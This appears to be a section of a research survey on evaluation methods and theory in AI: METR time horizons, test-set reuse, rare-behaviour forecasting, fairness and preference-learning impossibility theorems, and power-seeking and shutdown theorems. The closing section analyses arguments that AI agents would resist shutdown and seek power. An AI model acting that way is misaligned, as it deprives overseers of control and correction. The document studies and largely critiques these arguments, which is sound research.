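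Error bars are easy to produce with Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute that has a built-in function for the standard error. METR moved its own evaluations to Inspect in January (METR, 2026). METR and the research group Epoch AI publish intervals with their headline estimates. Meta gave confidence intervals in its Llama 3 report, though Miller found them probably too narrow on reading tests because Meta had ignored the clusters. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gave margins of error for its rates of harmless responses. Researchers also face some pressure to report error bars, since a checklist for conference papers, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), includes questions about whether they do so and how they calculated them. These examples don't show that developers routinely use clustered or paired errors,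 the parts of Miller's advice that go beyond a first statistics course.

Use of the basic formula is thus well documented, but it can't be credited to Miller's paper, since Meta's report came first. Evaluators could also estimate error bars without the theorem behind the formula by recomputing the score on many random resamples of the questions, as OpenAI's evaluation software did. The clustering correction's effect on the error bars has been measured, but it is unknown whether better error bars have changed any decision about a model.

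### Item response theory and METR's time horizons

An average score gives an easy question the same weight as a hard one, and it can't compare models that took different tests. Psychologists met both problems in educational testing and developed item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

P(success) = σ(β × (ability − difficulty))

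This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of one of the competitors. The number β sets how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty.

The units of ability have no natural meaning. METR's solution, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is to measure difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. For each model, METR fits

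log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time. The 50% time horizon is the t at which P is one half, or 2^(α/β). It describes the difficulty of tasks, and not how long a model can work unattended.

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks this didn't yield a usable figure, so METR relies on an expert's value instead. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values for later models, from METR's data file:

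| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Claude Opus 4.6's odds of success fall from 4-to-1 on 70-minute tasks to even on 12-hour tasks. The longer tasks are about 3.4 doublings of the shorter ones, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third.

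The intervals widen because the suite has few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, although she works at METR. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November update to its evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

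### Disputes over the horizons

Critics mostly accept that AI time horizons are growing fast, but they dispute what the individual numbers mean. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They instead fitted a flexible curve shared by all 26 models, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

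The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

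Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's model ignores this variation and that its 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten as a result. METR (2026) acknowledged part of the problem in a March note, explaining that its logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which tend to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one.

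A different set of tasks gives very different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take people, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours and GPT-5 at 14.5. The doubling time is 4.8 months, close to the 4.3 months that one reanalysis found in METR's data. The rate of growth is therefore much better supported than any single horizon, and there is little evidence for a claim that a model "can do 12 hours of work".

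### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies similar mathematics to 41 benchmarks at once. Few models have been tested on all of them, but enough have been tested on several for the fit to place every benchmark and model on one scale. A model's expected score on each benchmark is a logistic function of its value on this scale, which is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

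Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 the highest value of any model released up to the start of August 2026, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of it, so their order is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

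Progress can be called "faster" only if a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 and from 100 to 115 are equal steps only because the scoring model makes them so. Evaluators also choose benchmarks with current models in mind. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and cites a similar one in METR's time horizons as support, but a measurement problem common to both could produce the same pattern. This criticism doesn't apply to rankings, which don't depend on equal steps.

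The use of item response theory is well documented, because METR and Epoch AI both publish their methods and code. OpenAI also included METR's estimate in the system card for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind funded and helped write the paper behind Epoch AI's index. Practice would have been different without the theory. METR could still have reported success rates for short, medium and long tasks, but a single scale that outlasts any one benchmark needs a statistical model of this kind. The only evidence of measured effects concerns how well different curves predict held-out results. The METR graph has been very prominent in public debate, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes, but this doesn't establish that it changed how any developer trains or releases a model.

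### Repeated use of the same test

All these methods assume that nobody has used the test questions to build the model. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best on the test violates this assumption, even without seeing the questions.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The best will score about 51.6% by luck, which is harmless, but the submitter can use the scores to do much better. They keep every set that scored above 50%, reverse every answer in the others, and then submit the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sets. This combined set will score about 60%, although it contains no knowledge and would get 50% on new questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. In general, after k submissions on n questions, the error in the scores can grow like √(k/n)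 if each submission can depend on earlier scores, but only like √(log k / n) if it can't.

The same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy that draws on differential privacy. If the reported scores reveal very little about any single test question, nobody can tailor a model to those questions. In their "reusable holdout," a program compares a model's accuracy on the training data and the test set. If the two are close, it reports the training accuracy. Otherwise, it reports the test accuracy with added noise. The number of safe queries can then grow roughly with the square of n. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. A leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the submitter's previous best by a clear margin, and the possible error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

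Reusing test sets has caused much less overfitting in practice than in the worst case. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Newer models improved more on the new sets than on the old ones, whereas they should have improved less if years of tuning on the old sets had caused the fall. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how those images were selected. A study of 120 Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting from test set reuse.

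Evaluators had little reason to accept noisy or hidden scores. These remedies also require someone to keep the test labels private, but anyone could download ImageNet's validation images and labels and compute a score.

Language models then brought a more direct threat, because they are trained on text from the web, where many test questions appear with answers. A model can memorize these without anyone submitting to a leaderboard. Neither the reusable holdout nor the Ladder protects against this contamination, because both control only what leaks through scores. Evaluators keep questions secret and write new ones. Artificial Analysis runs one of its tests on 657 tasks that their developer, Zapier, keeps private, and METR runs open models only through providers that agree to retain no data.

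Developers still select models by score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of the Chatbot Arena ranking, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors above its true level on average. Even so, no major language model benchmark is known to use the Ladder or the reusable holdout. The theory describes a real danger, but the measured effect has been small, and the theory does not guide how language models are evaluated.

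### Forecasting rare behavior

A model that behaves well on 1,000 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same prompts by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure. They use the elicitation probability, which is the share of responses to a prompt that would show the unwanted behavior if many were sampled.

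Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, describes the upper tail of such a measure. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, for a transformed version of the elicitation probability. If p(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, this gives

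−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 22,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,100. The natural logarithm of the probability goes from −10 to −7, so this tenfold step multiplies it by 0.7. Two more tenfold steps bring it to −3.4, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behavior about 3% of the time.

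In the main experiments, Claude models were asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Using the forecasts to decide which of two models was better to search for harmful prompts gave the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

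Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and also produced accurate forecasts. More seriously, the method assumes users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did, but an attacker will adapt to whatever the model refuses. The fit also depends on only ten data points, so a different sample of prompts can change it considerably. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends this work by combining a more efficient estimate for each prompt with extreme-value theory to predict the worst case among unseen prompts.

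The 2025 paper had ten authors, eight of them at Anthropic, which makes internal use plausible, but there is no documented case of a developer basing a release decision on such a forecast. The method passes only one of the three tests, the one for a measured effect, and only for the accuracy of its predictions. If a developer did adopt it, much of the credit would belong to the theory, because the ordinary practice of counting failures does not show how to extrapolate when there are none. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was three orders of magnitude, since checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have been too expensive. After release, a developer could check such a forecast against its own usage logs.

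## Impossibility theorems on fairness and preferences

Evaluators often want a system to meet several reasonable conditions at once, but some theorems prove that no system can meet certain combinations of them. The best-known examples concern fairness between groups of people. They date from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Other theorems show limits on what developers can learn from people's preferences and behavior, or on how reliably anyone could test a system's alignment with human values.

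### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. It had compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high risk score. Among people who reoffended, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low score.

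Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same for black and white defendants, because similar shares of high scorers in each group reoffended. The company, later renamed Equivant, argued in *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. Anthony Flores and colleagues also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica stood by its findings, and its *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and later offenses.

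Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the main figures on both sides could be correct. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The precision, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool doesn't flag.
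- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

In a group of N people, p × N reoffend, and the tool flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, where the base rate is 50%, the tool flags 350 of the 500 people who reoffend and 150 of the 500 who don't, so its false positive rate is 30%. In the second, where the base rate is 30%, it flags 210 of the 300 who reoffend and 90 of the 700 who don't, so its false positive rate is about 13%. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 13% without losing precision would mean missing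 70% of its reoffenders instead of 30%.

The base rates in the Broward County data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The rest of the gap ProPublica found arose because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. The identity therefore makes only some of the imbalance unavoidable. It also takes the base rates as given, but the data record arrests, and police may be more likely to arrest people from one group than the other for the same conduct.

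Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tools that output probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

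p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only when one of these cases approximately holds. The result also applies to human judges who estimate probabilities.

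The theorem creates a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all three conditions. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that calibration within groups is the only usual statistical criterion that fairness could require, and that a perfectly fair procedure can produce unequal error rates.

### Toolkits, audits and language models

Fairness software now usually offers a choice of measures instead of a single score. IBM's AI Fairness 360, released in 2018, includes more than 70. Aequitas, an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, has a decision tree to help users pick one. Britain's data protection regulator warns organizations that fairness measures often conflict. This guidance is consistent with the theorems, which probably encouraged it.

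The law has influenced some audits more than the theorems have. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an audit that compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. This comparison follows a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978. It does not use error rates, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed, so the auditor never faces the trade-off in the theorems.

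Evaluations of general-purpose language models rarely use these measures, and *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) explains why. Group fairness metrics compare a model's classifications between groups, often given the correct labels, while a chatbot serves many populations and purposes at once. A request for a poem has no correct label and often no identifiable group. Developers who test for bias are more likely to use a benchmark such as BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Developers rarely publish even these results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compared seven leading models and found that most entries for BBQ and other responsible-AI benchmarks were empty, although developers also run internal tests that they don't publish in comparable form.

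The identity applies again when someone uses a language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as which job applicants to interview. The employer would have to choose the fairness measure, because the model's developer can't know every group and base rate in advance.

### Preference learning as a vote

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons from many people also have to reconcile conflicting demands, though they may not notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when people want different things, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the other responses. This result assumes unlimited data, a separate reward for every response and all pairs compared equally often.

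The short proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where each response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted chance rises with the reward, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments.

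Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to B, but B has the higher Borda count. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these numbers gives B a reward about 0.3 above A's, so the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%.

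B may still be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But comparisons don't show how much people care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grants is worth 1.2 units on average, yet it loses four comparisons out of five.

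Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to like B least, B's count would drop to 40%, and A would win with 60%. This matters more for feedback from the public than from hired annotators, who have little to gain by misstating their preferences.

A routine step in data preparation can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each comparison and keep only the majority verdict. Training on these verdicts amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In this example, A wins both of its contests. This step, which a developer may think of as removing noise, changes which response the reward model favors.

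The theorem led to an experiment on combining different goals. In Anthropic's public preference data, people judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these data and tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. They also trained a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response, and scored responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. They did not train a chatbot with either reward model. Meta had already avoided the problem more simply in Llama 2 by training a separate reward model for each goal.

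### Arrow's theorem and proposals for training

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a voting rule for three or more options must copy one person's ranking if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair of options without regard to the others. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies to RLHF both this theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen on individual rights.

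Borda count violates Arrow's condition about other options. In the example, removing C makes A the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. For language models, the options are the responses the developer happened to sample, so extra paraphrases of C would raise B's count further. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone must decide how to measure similarity.

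Unlimited Borda count respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks that response higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and the loss may be lower if they get a unanimous pair wrong to fit the others better. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in real reward models, which usually learn their features during training. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that always respects unanimity and follows the majority on every pair when some weighted sum can do so.

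Other proposals drop the single reward. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win at least half of its direct comparisons against any rival policy. In the example it would choose A, which beats both alternatives. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it would choose randomly among the three. Halpern and colleagues report a bound on the ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value this method achieves in the worst case. If η measures how decisively people choose the option they value more, the ratio is at most about η/2 for large η, and no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a lower ratio. For training on Bradley-Terry rewards without a KL penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

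*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for using social choice methods in alignment, and *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs loss functions that match chosen voting rules. Work on the theory continues, for example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). However, no developer is publicly known to have chosen a voting rule for a production reward model because of these theorems.

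The closest case is probably Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the list it used to train Claude 3. This use of public input didn't depend on Arrow's theorem or the Borda result.

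### Rewards that behavior cannot reveal

Even one person's choices don't determine what that person values. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. They pointed out that many reward functions explain any behavior equally well. If the reward is always zero, for example, every policy is optimal.

Their analysis assumed that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and described a person by a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. An annotator who picks a flattering but false answer may value flattery, or may value truth and have made a mistake. With no restriction on the planner, any reward is compatible with any behavior, even when an observer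 knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behavior is generally not the right one, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. One that contains little more is that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and always seeks the immediate reward. A realistic account of human values and biases would be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives another explanation of nearly the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what we think and always fails to get it. The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal.

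Developers get around the problem by making an assumption about the planner. With Bradley-Terry, they assume that people's errors are random. This lets them recover the rewards, but it also means that any systematic error is treated as a preference. If annotators regularly mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will learn that they value confidence. More comparisons of the same kind won't fix this, but developers can give annotators time and tools to check facts, or replace their judgment with a verifiable reward where one exists.

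RLHF already used this assumption before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, and there is no documented case of a developer changing a training recipe because of their theorem. The theorem does explain why developers can't drop the assumption, however much data they have.

### Rice's theorem and tests of one model

Arguments from computability seem to rule out much more. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs a particular word. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a standard proof, which works as follows for alignment.

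No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it is aligned. Suppose a checker could. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M and then does something harmful if M finishes. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step, so we can count it as aligned. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether M ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that it always halts, because they can't verify an arbitrary model afterwards.

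The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that it may still be possible to settle the question for a particular program, as engineers did for the seL4 microkernel.

A language model with fixed limits on its input and output always halts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has about 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so in principle a computer could run them all and examine the responses. The number of prompts makes this impossible in practice, and would do so even if Rice's theorem were false. An agent that writes and runs its own code is more like an arbitrary program, though its developer can still limit how long it runs. In either case, evaluators test a sample of prompts and accept some uncertainty about the rest.

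### Which theorems offer a choice

The fairness theorems describe tradeoffs that evaluators can measure and choose between. A bank that knows which borrowers defaulted can estimate error rates and precision for each group, decide which mistakes do more harm, and move its cutoff, although it has to estimate what would have happened to the people it rejected. Developers could use the Borda result in a similar way if they recorded who made each comparison. They could then fit reward models under several voting rules and see where the models disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't allow such a comparison, because behavior alone doesn't contain the information needed to identify a person's preferences.

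One defense of impossibility theorems is that they stop futile work, even when they don't offer a choice. This is persuasive for fairness, because without the theorems a company could spend years looking for an algorithm that equalizes precision and both error rates, and its critics could keep demanding one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result can likewise keep researchers from expecting more data or a preference for simplicity to reveal human values. The defense is weaker for the theorem on unhackable rewards, since developers were already using proxies they knew to be imperfect. The lower bound on hallucination at least leaves abstention as an alternative. The defense doesn't apply to Rice's theorem, since no laboratory is known to have been looking for a checker that works on every possible program.

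## Power-seeking and shutdown theorems

An AI system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to stay switched on, because it can do little to achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Both arguments were informal, but researchers have since proved theorems about when seeking power is optimal and when a system would let people switch it off.

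### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite number of states and actions, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy earns as much total reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less if the discount factor γ is below 1.

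They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of (V(s) − R(s))

where V(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in that state and can't change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

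Suppose an agent comes to a fork. Going left switches it off, which is modeled as an end state it can never leave. Going right leads to a junction where it can choose among three other end states. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from the end state. The off state's reward averages 1/2, and the best of the other three averages 3/4. These averages are also the power of the off state and of the junction, respectively. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three-quarters of the time. If only the next state's reward matters, each direction is optimal half the time.

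The theorem doesn't require rewards of this kind. If a reward function makes the off state best, swapping the off state's reward with that of another end state makes going right best. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Six give the off state the highest reward, and the other 18 favor going right. The same argument works whenever the options in one direction include a copy of the options in the other, meaning a set that matches them after some states swap names.

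In the paper, "most reward functions" means that for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the direction with more options as favor the other. Every rearrangement counts equally, however odd it would be as a goal, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a developer will choose a reward function that favors power, or that training will produce an agent with such a goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

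The paper also proves that agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time tend not to end up in any one particular state where they could stay forever. The off state is one example, and a spot on the floor where a robot could stand idle is another. Shutdown is special because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that wants to end up anywhere else has to avoid it entirely. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

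### Retargetable and trained agents

Real systems are seldom optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their example, Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For each setting that leads to death, swapping the roles of death and either fruit gives a setting that leads to that fruit. At least twice as many settings therefore lead to survival as to death.

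The condition covers many kinds of agent, but it makes the conclusion weaker than the title suggests. A program that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three, so it satisfies the theorem without seeking anything. A program that always picks death, whatever its settings, does not satisfy the condition.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent that learned to reach the coin and one that learned to reach the end of the level would have behaved identically in training, and they behave differently only when the coin is somewhere else.

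Suppose such an agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. The training data don't constrain its rewards there, so swapping those rewards produces another goal that fits the data. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, and it cares enough about the future, at least n out of every n + 1 such goals favor avoiding shutdown (at least 90% when n is 9).

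Two of the assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list are especially doubtful: that the agent learns a goal, and that training selects this goal at random from all those that fit. The new situation must also be completely disconnected from the training data, a condition that is hard to apply to a language model trained on much of the web.

### Objections to counting goals

The same kind of counting gives wrong answers about neural networks in cases that researchers can check. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope discussed a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly every function that fits the 992 examples gets most of the others wrong. Counting functions would lead one to expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalized. Counting leaves out the fact that training favors some functions over others, for reasons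 that theorists only partly understand. Belrose and Pope were criticizing a different argument, about AI systems that scheme against their developers, but their objection applies equally to the assumption that a system's goal is drawn at random from those that fit the training data.

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the first two theorems, now criticizes such inferences. He has called both papers irrelevant counting arguments and said that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. His main objection concerns the word "reward." In the policy gradient formula, the reward only sets how strongly training reinforces each sampled response, and nothing makes the trained network treat reward as a goal or even represent it. Turner rejects the claim that the theorems show ordinary training will produce a power-seeking system, but he still worries about people who deliberately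 build agents and give them large-scale projects.

The result also depends on how states are defined. For a chatbot, one natural choice is to treat all the text so far as the state. If the conversation never ends, every possible next word leaves an equally large tree of continuations, so the theorem predicts no preference among the words. A tendency to seek power appears only if the model of the environment includes something an action can close off, such as access to an account or a server. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents than to chatbots, but it doesn't predict what goals an agent will have.

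### Replies from philosophers

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that give it more choices later, but no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Even the bias toward preserving desires is in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

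Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related point about how much power agents would seek. The case for catastrophe in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report requires agents that pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A proof that agents tend to keep their options open establishes much less than that.

Thorstad also tests the theorem by replacing the off state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. A developer could then solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, which is absurd. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the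 original argument about shutdown relied on that number. Thorstad's objection seems largely right. To answer it, a theorem would have to weight states by how much they matter to the goals that training produces, and nobody knows how to do that.

Thorstad is less convincing when he cites a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumors to speed up cancer research. A model's answer to a hypothetical case is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

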